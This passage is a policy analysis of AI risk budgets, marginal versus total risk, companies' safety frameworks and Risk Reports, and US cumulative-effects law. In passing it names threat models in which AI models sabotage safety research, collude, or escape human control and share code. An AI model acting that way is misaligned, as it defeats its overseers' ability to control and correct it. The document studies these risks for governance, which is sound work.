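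The pesticide and clean-air schemes can keep running totals because people can measure doses and concentrations in common units. The aviation and nuclear budgets consist of probabilities. The aviation scheme avoids adding them up, and in the nuclear case one operator adds them for one site. A risk budget for the whole AI industry would require a running total of the probability of catastrophe across competing companies, which none of the four regimes keeps.

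### Risk thresholds for single AI systems

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI brought numerical risk limits from other industries into the AI debate. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon. AI companies had begun to adopt capability thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues found that the companies did not appear to have clear limits on the risk they would accept.

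One argument for risk thresholds is that they address harm directly. A capability that sounds dangerous may cause little harm if nobody with bad intentions can use it, for instance because society has prepared its defences. Risk thresholds can also measure cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. And a company that fixes the limit in advance finds it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. This last argument is stronger for a limit on total risk, because without one a company can always describe its next release as a small addition.

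Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then rely on the capability thresholds. A company would trace the steps from a model's abilities to deaths or damage, estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too high, and require more protection from that point on. They did not want companies to base release decisions on risk thresholds, because they considered AI risk estimates "highly unreliable".

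Their example of a risk threshold is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. This threshold limits one system, so ten systems could each use the full allowance. A company that wanted to limit its total risk would also need to divide the allowance among its releases.

Companies were slow to adopt even the first step. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of five AI companies as of March 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after mitigation. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its writers think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligent AI at the current level of understanding. They are hardly neutral about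 the companies, but this finding is easy to check against the frameworks.

### Dividing 1% among 100 releases

Suppose a regulator accepts a 1% chance per year that AI releases cause a catastrophe, and expects 100 releases to be in use throughout the year. Dividing that limit equally allows each release a risk of 1% ÷ 100, or 0.01%. If the releases are independent and all exactly at their limit, their combined risk is 0.995%. Even if they aren't independent, the combined risk can't exceed the sum of the limits, 1%, so the regulator doesn't need to know how the releases are related, as long as each release's 0.01% includes any harm from its interaction with the others.

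This per-release limit is strict compared with the 0.1% per deployment period that Clymer and colleagues used as an example, and it gets stricter as the number of releases grows. With 1,000 releases, each would get 0.001%. If the regulator had already promised 0.01% to each of the first 100, nothing would be left for the other 900.

Equal shares can also make a regulator reject releases that would fit within the total. Suppose 90 of the 100 releases each have a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, which adds up to 0.009%. The other ten could each have a chance of about 0.099% without taking the sum above 1%, but all ten would be rejected for exceeding their equal share of 0.01%. With a running balance, the regulator would approve them. However, a single early release could then use half the budget, unless the regulator capped how much any one applicant could use.

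A company could enforce a limit on the total risk from its own releases, because it knows what it has released and can switch off an old model to make room for a new one. A limit across companies would require somebody else to track the total and have the power to refuse applications, and for most AI releases today nobody outside the developer has clear authority to refuse. The rule for what happens once the limit is reached would matter a great deal commercially. If the first companies to apply used up all the allowed risk, their competitors would have to wait or buy reductions from them, much as a new factory does under the Clean Air Act.

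### The budget in CENTRY

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose an explicit risk budget for AI, although they divide it among the parts of one system. The total budget B is the sum of the amounts allowed for data, hardware and models:

B = B(D) + B(H) + B(M), with R ≤ B

R is the system's risk, defined as expected harm, which is the sum over all outcomes of the size of each harm multiplied by its probability. This definition also counts small but certain harms, which a limit on the probability of catastrophe ignores. But it treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same as one certain death, and many people would want a stricter limit on the first.

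The proposal also requires each part to stay within its own limit. As with equal shares for releases, a system whose total is under B can still fail this test if one part exceeds its limit while the others are well below theirs.

CENTRY is a design for software that monitors a system from the outside. It predicts what the system will do, compares the prediction with what happens, and infers which part is the likely source of a problem. It can then restrict that part. Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. The assistant says confidently, and without citing a source, that two drugs need no special monitoring when taken together. The software had put the probability of such an answer at only 4%. It infers a 97.7% probability that the data component is in a risky state, which is above the 30% threshold for data. It therefore cuts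 off a poor source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may answer confidently. It predicts that the probability of a risky state will then fall to about 2%.

Banerjee and Raju chose these numbers for illustration, and they acknowledge that they have not yet tested the framework on large AI systems or benchmark datasets. Their proofs depend on assumptions, such as that the software's probability estimates are accurate to within a known margin. The percentages in the example measure the software's confidence that something is wrong with a part, not the probability of harm, so nobody could add them up and compare the total with a limit on deaths.

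To use the budget for many releases, one could replace the three parts with n releases and write B = b1 + b2 + ... + bn, where each b is the risk allowed for one release. Banerjee and Raju do not do this, though they mention that further terms could represent interactions among several AI systems. The new equation is easy to write down, but it provides no way to find out whether a given release is within its share.

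### Are the estimates good enough to divide?

The main objection to a risk budget for AI is that risk estimates are too uncertain to justify dividing it. Dividing the budget makes this problem worse because each share is smaller than the whole, while the errors in the estimates stay the same size. For example, one proof in CENTRY divides the permitted chance of exceeding a budget among the three parts and several future moments, and requires each estimate to be below its share by at least the known margin of error. Under this rule, each of the 100 releases would get a share of 0.01%. If estimates could be too low by 0.02 percentage points, no release could pass, even with an estimate of zero.

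Testing could not settle the matter directly either. If each year that a release is in use counted as an independent trial, a regulator would need about 30,000 such years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 0.01%. Indirect evidence, such as a filter's failure rate, can reduce the number of years needed, but only with assumptions about attackers and how an attack would unfold, which are among the most uncertain parts of the estimate.

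Koessler and colleagues add that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. A shared budget would strengthen that incentive, because a company that understated the risk of one release would get it approved and also have more of the budget left for the next.

Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering means putting a number on uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and then updating it. They point out that NASA and others with hard technical problems often publish both their estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which they would stop. This is a good argument for making estimates. A published guess of 1% gives outsiders more to check and object to than a statement that the risk is acceptable. But a regulator couldn't necessarily use such guesses to choose between a company claiming 0.008% and one claiming 0.012%, because the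 gap might not reflect a real difference in risk.

A regulator could allow releases whose risk is uncertain but count more risk against the total limit for them. When data on a new kind of aircraft system are inadequate, the FAA expects extra caution in the analysis or design, which the maker may relax once it has experience from service. An AI regulator could count 0.1% against the total risk limit by default for every release above a certain capability threshold, and count less if the developer produced good evidence. As with the risk cup, companies would gain room under the limit by reducing uncertainty. They would also have a strong reason to present weak evidence as good evidence, so somebody would have to check it.

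The coarsest option is to limit the number of releases. Suppose experts agree only that a release of a certain kind carries a yearly risk between 0.01% and 0.1%. A total yearly limit of 1% then allows between 10 and 100 of them at a time, and a cautious regulator would choose 10. The estimate is still uncertain, but the regulator uses it once, to set the number, instead of arguing about it with every applicant. A separate count could limit how many releases rely on the same filter. For that limit, the regulator would need to know who uses the filter, but not how likely it is to fail.

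Aviation also has a precedent for cases where nobody can credibly estimate a probability. The FAA exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rules because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

A limit on the number of releases would treat a translation tool the same as a model that can help design pathogens, so it would have to apply only to dangerous models. Companies could get around it by selling several models as one product or calling a major upgrade the same release. It would also ignore how many people use each model. It would therefore be safer to limit the number of models in service above a stated capability, and to set a separate limit on how much they are used.

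The places would be valuable, and if companies could keep them indefinitely, ten old models with weak protections could keep out a safer new one. A regulator could make each place expire after a year, so that old models would have to qualify again alongside new ones. This works less well for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw them. Each would have to keep its place for as long as people were likely to use it.

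## Marginal risk, total risk and the choice of baseline

A regulator with a risk budget compares the risk of each release with what remains of a fixed total. AI companies more often ask how much a release adds to existing risk. This marginal risk depends on the baseline, and some baselines make every release look harmless while total risk keeps rising.

### Four baselines

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several baselines. A developer can compare its model with what people can do without AI, with its own previous model, or with a competitor's. It can also use a fixed past date, for example by comparing its model with those available in 2023. The paper cites Alaga and Chen (2025) for this last option.

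In an invented example, the yearly chance of a large biological attack would be 1.00% without AI, was 1.05% with the models of 2023, and is 1.50% today. A company then replaces its current model with a more capable one, and the chance rises to 1.52%.

| Baseline | Added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.52 |
| The models of 2023 | 0.47 |
| The company's previous model | 0.02 |
| A rival's equally capable model with a weaker filter | None |

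In the last row, the company compares two models instead of two states of the world. It reasons that anyone its model helps could have got the same help from the rival, so its release adds no risk. The reasoning is wrong here because the chance rose when some people who would never have tried the rival's model used the new one.

The 0.52 points would be a poor guide to this one decision, though, because most of that increase comes from models already on the market. If the company cancelled its release, the chance would still be 1.50%. Releasing the model adds 0.02 points, which is the number to weigh against its benefits.

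Marginal risk is also easier to estimate. Nobody knows today's chance of a biological attack to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but researchers can test whether people with some training in biology get further with the new model than with the old one. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general but criticize the competitor baseline.

That baseline is unusual in other industries. The "globally at least equivalent" principle in European transport regulation does compare a new system with existing ones. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest parallel they find is in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

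### How small increases compound

Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 5% above its current level. The first release takes the risk from 100 to 105, and the second takes it from 105 to 110.25. After ten releases, each at the limit, the risk is

100 × 1.05^10 = 163

or 63% higher than at the start, although every company obeyed the rule. After twenty it is 165% higher. The baseline works like a ratchet, because each approved increase becomes part of the level against which the next release is measured. The same thing can happen inside one company that compares each model only with its predecessor.

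The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls this "risk creep". It adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

With a fixed baseline of 100 and a ceiling 25% above it, the first four releases raise the risk to 121.6. The fifth would raise it to 127.6, so the regulator refuses it. The regulator could approve it if it added less than about 2.8%, or if someone withdrew an earlier model. As with clean-air permits, the refused applicant may be no worse than those approved earlier.

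A fixed baseline can also penalise developers for changes they didn't cause. If cheaper laboratory equipment raised the risk from 100 to 110 before anyone released a model, there would be room for only two releases at 5% each. The Forum raises this problem, since threats change partly for reasons unrelated to AI. It also warns that a fixed standard could hold back the developers who follow it while others proceed with weaker safeguards. In the example, a company that ignored the ceiling would use up the room left for companies that kept to it.

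A regulator could respond by updating the baseline periodically, but this would bring the ratchet back. If the baseline rose each year to the level just reached, and the ceiling stayed 25% above it, the risk could triple in five years. The regulator would do better to keep the old baseline and record separately how much of the increase came from AI.

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), already uses a fixed date for part of its assessment. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons. A model crosses it if the team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, where "otherwise" can mean a world with only the best models of 2023. On that baseline, an Anthropic model that can replace such a specialist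 crosses the threshold even if a rival's 2026 model can already do the same. Anthropic considers competitors' models only afterwards, when it decides how much protection to apply.

### Lowering protection because a competitor has less

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The argument is that if a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker protection, a company that keeps stricter protection puts itself at a disadvantage without making the world much safer.

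To rely on this argument, a company has to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's mitigations are weaker, and that lowering its own mitigations would leave total risk roughly unchanged. All of this is difficult to show, and a company may be unsure even about its own model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model required them. Companies may also exaggerate what their models can do and keep some mitigations secret, and they have an interest in concluding that their own protection is good and a rival's is poor.

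Suppose a company knows all the facts about its rival. Whether total risk stays the same then depends largely on whether one model's risk replaces another's or adds to it. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues give three conditions, all of which have to hold:

- Bad actors know about the rival's riskier model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

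They rate the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. Suppose 100 people a year look for help with a biological weapon. Of these, 40 know about a little-known rival's model that has no filter, and they get help from it. The other 60 try only a famous company's model, whose filter stops them. If the famous company removes its filter because the rival has none, the number who get help rises from 40 to 100. The filter would be useless only if all 100 already knew about the rival's model and could use it.

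Accidents are different, because users don't seek out the most dangerous model. Suppose two companies each handle 50 million conversations about health a year, and a safeguard reduces the share containing dangerous advice from one in a million to one in ten million. If only the first company uses the safeguard, there are 5 + 50 = 55 dangerous conversations a year. If it drops the safeguard to match its rival, there are 100. The safeguard prevents 45 dangerous conversations a year whatever the rival does.

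Williams and colleagues think the argument is weaker still for models that might escape human control. If one such model carries a 1% chance of escape, a second could double that chance, and escaped models might exchange code or strategies. A careless rival therefore gives a company at most a partial excuse. That excuse applies to misuse by well-informed people, and the company would have to show that the people its safeguards stop are well informed.

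Even companies that judged all this correctly could end up with lower standards. Williams and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom", in which one company drops its protections and the others quickly follow to keep up. The least responsible company then sets the standard for the industry. They also describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which companies lower their protections at different times, each by an amount that adds little risk. Risk increases as it does in the ratchet, but through weaker mitigation instead of new releases. This may be harder to notice, because weakening a filter on an existing model attracts less attention than a launch.

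Courts have dealt with arguments about marginal risk before. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two was enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine, but some legal systems would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims, especially a company that recognised a risk, protected against it and later weakened the protection because a competitor had weakened its own.

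### What the companies' clauses allow

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards in one of the areas it tracks if it could "rigorously confirm" that another developer had a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and announce the change publicly. It also had to remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

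These are substantial conditions, but staying ahead of the weakest rival is a low bar. If a company's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stops 90%, the company could drop to 91% and still be ahead, while letting through nine times as many dangerous requests as before. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it is met.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 stated that certain mitigations would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". It also allowed lower security for a model whose capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. The February 2025 version went further and said that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on what others did. Unlike OpenAI's clause, these passages do not require the company to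 announce a change or to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's.

Meta's February 2025 framework included the comparison in its threshold. A model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical under this definition. Clymer and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe caused by a developer's systems has the same gap.

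Anthropic has changed its approach more than once. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, a clause allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

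In February 2026, version 3.0 reversed this arrangement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy started from strict mitigations, which Anthropic could relax if competitors did not match them. The new policy starts from a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Strict measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not implement the required mitigations, but promised to maintain its existing protections whatever competitors do.

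An appendix to version 3.4 sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic alone has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection and delay until it does.
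- If a competitor has a significantly better mitigation that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix does not cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies have highly capable models and at least one has weak protection. Neither duty to delay applies then, because Anthropic is not the only leader and not all of its competitors are safe. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this is only a statement of intent.

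The old and new clauses also differ in what happens when the facts are unclear. OpenAI's clause requires proof that a rival's safeguards are weak before the company can lower its own. Anthropic's clause obliges the company to match its rivals only if there is strong evidence that they are safe. Companies know little about each other's mitigations, so the evidence will often be missing. OpenAI's safeguards then stay where they are, while Anthropic stays at its lower starting level.

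Anthropic defends the change by arguing that total risk depends on all developers. If one careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a fair objection to unconditional pauses, but every developer that considers itself more careful than average can make it, and if they all do, none of them pauses.

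Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, but later viewed it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought the old clause would have tempted it to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain a promise it won't fulfil. How much the public gains from this honesty depends on what the company discloses, and version 3.0 introduced a new kind of disclosure.

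### What a Risk Report covers

Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the catastrophic risk from its models and activities, whereas a system card accompanies the release of a particular model. Under version 3.4, each Risk Report covers every publicly released model as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It must describe the mitigations for those models, discuss how effective they are, state how much risk remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

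Anthropic's reports cover a model that only its own staff use if the company determines that the model could pose significantly more risk than those in an earlier report. This test applies to risks from misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) and from automated research. The reports always cover models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The baseline is the company's own previously reported models. Unreported internal models are not added to it, so a series of small increases in risk across them would eventually count as significant.

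Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination.

The policy also restricts the use of marginal risk to justify going ahead. If Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must describe how its models and mitigations compare with competitors'. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must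 approve the report. These rules apply only if Anthropic itself judges the industry-wide risk to be high.

### The February and August ratings

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), from February, rated four threats:

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI system sabotages the organisation that uses it, for example by altering safety research | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up technical progress dangerously | Very low |
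| Individuals or small groups obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups develop new kinds of these weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The second report came out in August and covered the situation on 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, says that two of the four ratings rose, neither above "low". Misalignment, the category that replaced sabotage, went from "very low" to "low". The blog also reports a worse assessment for known kinds of weapons, after the company found a long-standing gap in its filters. It says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the February rating was "very low", so it seems to have risen too.

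Anthropic confirmed the change for misalignment when it later assessed Claude Fable 5.1, and attributed it to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests. So a rating can rise because the company has become less sure, even if it has not measured more danger. A rating can also stay the same while the evidence for it gets weaker. The August report covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

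The August report had a coverage date of 15 July, so it excluded Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after that date but before the report appeared. Anthropic can analyse such a model separately, but readers then have to work out for themselves how it changes the ratings for the whole set.

### Are the risks combined or listed?

Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports on its policy page as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The February ratings only partly fit that description. Each threat gets one rating for all the company's activities, which is more than a list of separate approvals. But the ratings are in words rather than numbers, and they come mostly from an analysis of the most capable model, with a shorter discussion of the others.

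This shortcut is reasonable when one model accounts for nearly all of the risk. It can fail if a less capable model also has weaker protections, and the February report allowed for this. For known kinds of weapons, it examined both Claude Opus 4.6, which had the company's stronger protections, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model with only the weaker ones. Its discussion of sabotage also considered whether models could collude.

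Version 3.4 says Anthropic will assess each covered model and will probably analyse similar ones together to avoid repetition. Neither step adds up the risk across models. One analysis may fit two similar models, but their combined risk still depends on whether they would fail together. A reader who sees the word "low" can't tell whether Anthropic has calculated that combined risk.

Risks can also add up across the four threats. The February summary finds the risk low for "each" threat and concludes that Anthropic's work passes a cost-benefit test for society. If "low" meant 0.5% for each of the four, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 2%. Society might accept either figure, but accepting 2% is a different decision from accepting 0.5%. The overall assessment section takes up less than a page, which leaves little room to explain the step from the separate risks to the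 overall conclusion.

The reports' "absolute" risk is a hypothetical figure. In February, Anthropic defined it as the industry-wide risk if all developers had models and practices like its own, and defined marginal risk as what its systems add to the risks from other developers' systems. The absolute figure is a useful test of Anthropic's practices, because the company can't make its risk look small by pointing to worse competitors. But it can differ from the actual total. If Anthropic's yearly risk were 0.1% and there were five developers like it, the total would be at most 0.5%. If the other four each had a risk of 0.5% instead, the actual total could be as high as 2.1%, but the absolute figure would still be 0.5%.

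### Who checks the assessment

Anthropic writes its own Risk Reports. Williams and Freund welcome them, and noted in their review of version 3.0 that no other frontier company explained its decisions in this structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the Trust did not request one for the August report and should at least do so next time.

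METR, a research nonprofit in California, did an outside review of part of that report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in November, nearly three months after the report. METR saw a private version of the report and much other internal data, although Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

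That threshold has its own baseline, the normal pace of AI progress. Anthropic considers the threshold met if AI could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace, probably because of automation. The normal pace means both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Since July 2026, the policy has made clear that AI tools could make research much faster than it would be without them and still not cross the threshold, if other factors slowed progress by as much. Progress would then be no faster than in the past.

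*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models. A day earlier, it had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they leave some doubt about whether the competitor commitments and the duty of outside review apply. Both depend on a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has now met the threshold without saying that any current model does. The commitment for a company in the lead also applies when such a model is imminent, so it could already be relevant if Anthropic has a clear lead.

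The speed of development also affects how long a Risk Report stays useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a report published every six months has to cover about as much change as a yearly report did before.

More frequent and better-checked reports from Anthropic would still not show the industry's total risk. Anthropic has no access to its competitors' systems, and a total would require comparable figures from every major developer for the same threats and period. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic favours third parties that would decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate. Such a body would have all the reports in one place, but it could still approve them one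 at a time unless its mandate also required it to estimate total risk.

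## How courts and agencies count past and present effects

Environmental agencies have approved mines, dams and railways one at a time for decades, and courts have had to decide whether the agencies must also consider the projects' cumulative effects. These are the effects of an action added to those of past, present and foreseeable actions. Three rules have emerged. Under the first, an approver treats past harm as background and looks only at what the new project changes. Under the second, it adds past harm to the new harm and judges the total. Under the third, it stops approving projects once the total reaches a limit, as happens under US clean-air law when an area has used up its increment, the increase in pollution it is allowed.

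The rules can give different answers to the same application. Suppose a river's fish population needs 600 adults to survive, and earlier projects have reduced it to 640. A new project would kill 30. That is less than 5% of the current population, which may look acceptable. An agency that adds this loss to the earlier ones would see that only 610 fish would remain, and that another project of the same size would push the population below the minimum. If the law stopped approvals once the population fell to 650, to leave a margin, nobody could approve the new project until the population recovered.

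### Coal mines considered together

The main US law on the subject is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970. It requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it carries out, funds or approves a major project that would significantly affect the environment. The agency may still approve the project, however bad the effects are, unless another law forbids it.

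In 1973 the Sierra Club and other groups sued over coal mining in the Northern Great Plains, an area of 90,000 square miles in Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas. The Department of the Interior, which was leasing federal coal there and approving mining plans, wrote impact statements for particular mines or groups of mines. The plaintiffs wanted one statement for the whole region before the department approved any more leases or mining plans.

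In Kleppe v. Sierra Club (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to require an environmental impact statement for the whole region. NEPA requires a statement for a proposal, and nobody had proposed a regional plan. The Interior Department had studied the whole region, but those studies did not commit it to any level of mining. The Court thought that without a plan, nobody could predict how much mining would take place and so could not analyse its effects.

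The Court did accept part of the groups' argument. If several coal proposals pending before an agency at the same time will have a combined effect on a region, the agency must consider their effects together. Otherwise it can't properly compare its options, such as approving some mines and refusing others.

The agency chooses the region, however, and a challenger must show that the choice is arbitrary. The groups argued that each new mine would reduce the water available to the others. The department replied that the region had many separate underground water supplies, and that few mines were within 50 miles of another. The Court left such disagreements to the agency's expertise. Whether AI models share flaws is a similar factual question. In Kleppe, the department that judged whether the mines affected each other's water would also have had to do the extra work.

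Timing also affects which projects an agency assesses together. An agency does not have to include mines that companies are planning but have not yet proposed. When a company proposes one, the new statement counts the earlier mines as part of the existing environment. The Court also allowed an agency to approve one mine that has a complete statement and then treat it the same way when assessing the rest. Ten mines proposed a year apart could therefore get ten separate assessments, each starting from a slightly worse environment, instead of the joint assessment they would get if proposed together. If an AI regulator copied this rule, it would jointly assess only the releases awaiting a decision at the same time.

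Justice Marshall, in a partial dissent, objected that courts could intervene only after an agency had made a formal proposal. By then officials have largely made up their minds, and a court order to study the effects encourages them to justify what they have already decided. He would have let courts intervene earlier in a narrow class of cases.

### Must an agency list every past project?

In 1978 the White House Council on Environmental Quality issued rules that went further than Kleppe. They defined cumulative impact as the effect of an action "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever carries them out. Under this definition, individually minor actions can be significant collectively. An agency assessing a tenth mine now had to include the effects of the other nine, even if private companies had opened them years earlier.

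The rules did not settle how much an agency had to write about the past. In Lands Council v. Powell (2004, amended 2005), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a logging project in an Idaho national forest. The Forest Service had described earlier logging in general terms. The court said the agency should have given the time, type, place and scale of past harvests and explained how different logging methods had affected the land, so that readers could judge whether the new project was likely to repeat old damage.

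In June 2005 the council took a different view, advising agencies in new guidance that they could usually describe the present combined effect of past actions without detailing the history of each one. In League of Wilderness Defenders v. US Forest Service (2008), the Ninth Circuit deferred to this guidance and let the Forest Service combine past effects this way.

Both approaches add past effects to the new one and differ only in how much detail the agency must give. For a muddy stream, one present-day measurement may be enough, because fish respond to the water as it is now. A single description of present conditions is less useful if the harm has not appeared yet. Nobody can measure today's chance of an AI catastrophe directly, so an assessor would have to estimate it from a list of the models in use, their users and their safeguards. The list would also show that twelve releases rely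 on the same filter, which a single figure for total risk would not show.

### How US environmental review narrowed

NEPA never used the term "cumulative effects". The duty to count them was easier to weaken because it came mostly from the council's rules and from court decisions. In 2023 Congress amended the act to specify that agencies must cover the reasonably foreseeable effects of the proposed action. It also limited ordinary impact statements to 150 pages and gave agencies two years to finish them.

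In Marin Audubon, a 2024 case about tourist flights over national parks, two appeals judges concluded that the council had never had the authority to issue binding rules (Holland & Hart, *SCOTUS Reins In NEPA*, 2025). In February 2025 the council announced that it was withdrawing all its NEPA rules, including the definition of cumulative effects. It advised agencies to study reasonably foreseeable effects whether or not they were called cumulative. Agencies could still consider the combined effect of several projects, but no general federal rule now required them to.

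Three months later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Seven counties in Utah wanted to build an 88-mile railway from the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices. The Board studied the railway's effects on wetlands, wildlife and air quality, but did not fully analyse the extra oil drilling in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court found this inadequate and cancelled the Board's approval of the railway. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision.

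Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, gave several reasons:

- NEPA concerns the "proposed action", which was the railway. Oil wells and refineries were separate projects.
- A separate project breaks the chain of legal causation, even if it is foreseeable and would not happen without the first one.
- The board had no authority over drilling or refining.
- Courts should defer to an agency's choice of which effects to study, provided the choice falls within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

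He also argued that courts had demanded so much that agencies wrote ever longer statements, and that the delays had blocked projects of every kind, including wind farms. Delays would be a problem for AI as well, because a two-year study of a release would often still be unfinished when the company replaced the model.

The ruling also weakened the remedy for an inadequate impact statement. A court doesn't necessarily have to cancel the approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. An agency that leaves out a joint assessment may therefore lose on that point in court and still keep its approval.

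Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds. Railways must carry whatever lawful cargo customers bring, and the board could not reject this cargo because of what others would do with the oil. In her view, an agency needs to study only harms it could act on, whatever their size. The board had estimated that the extra oil could cause emissions equal to 0.04% to 0.1% of the world total, and the upper figure is about what Sweden emits. But she added that an agency with more authority to prevent harm has a greater duty to study it.

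Critics have mostly attacked the majority's account of causation. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) accepts that the proposed action is a sensible starting point, but argues that the Court's test is narrower than the proximate cause test in ordinary injury law. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* points out that if the board had rejected the railway, the Court would have let owners of oil rights sue because it would have traced their losses to that decision, yet it found the same causal chain too weak to require a study. The two rules have different purposes, since one governs who may sue and the other governs what an agency must write. But the comparison suggests that the Court was choosing how much to ask of agencies, not just observing that the railway and the wells were far apart.

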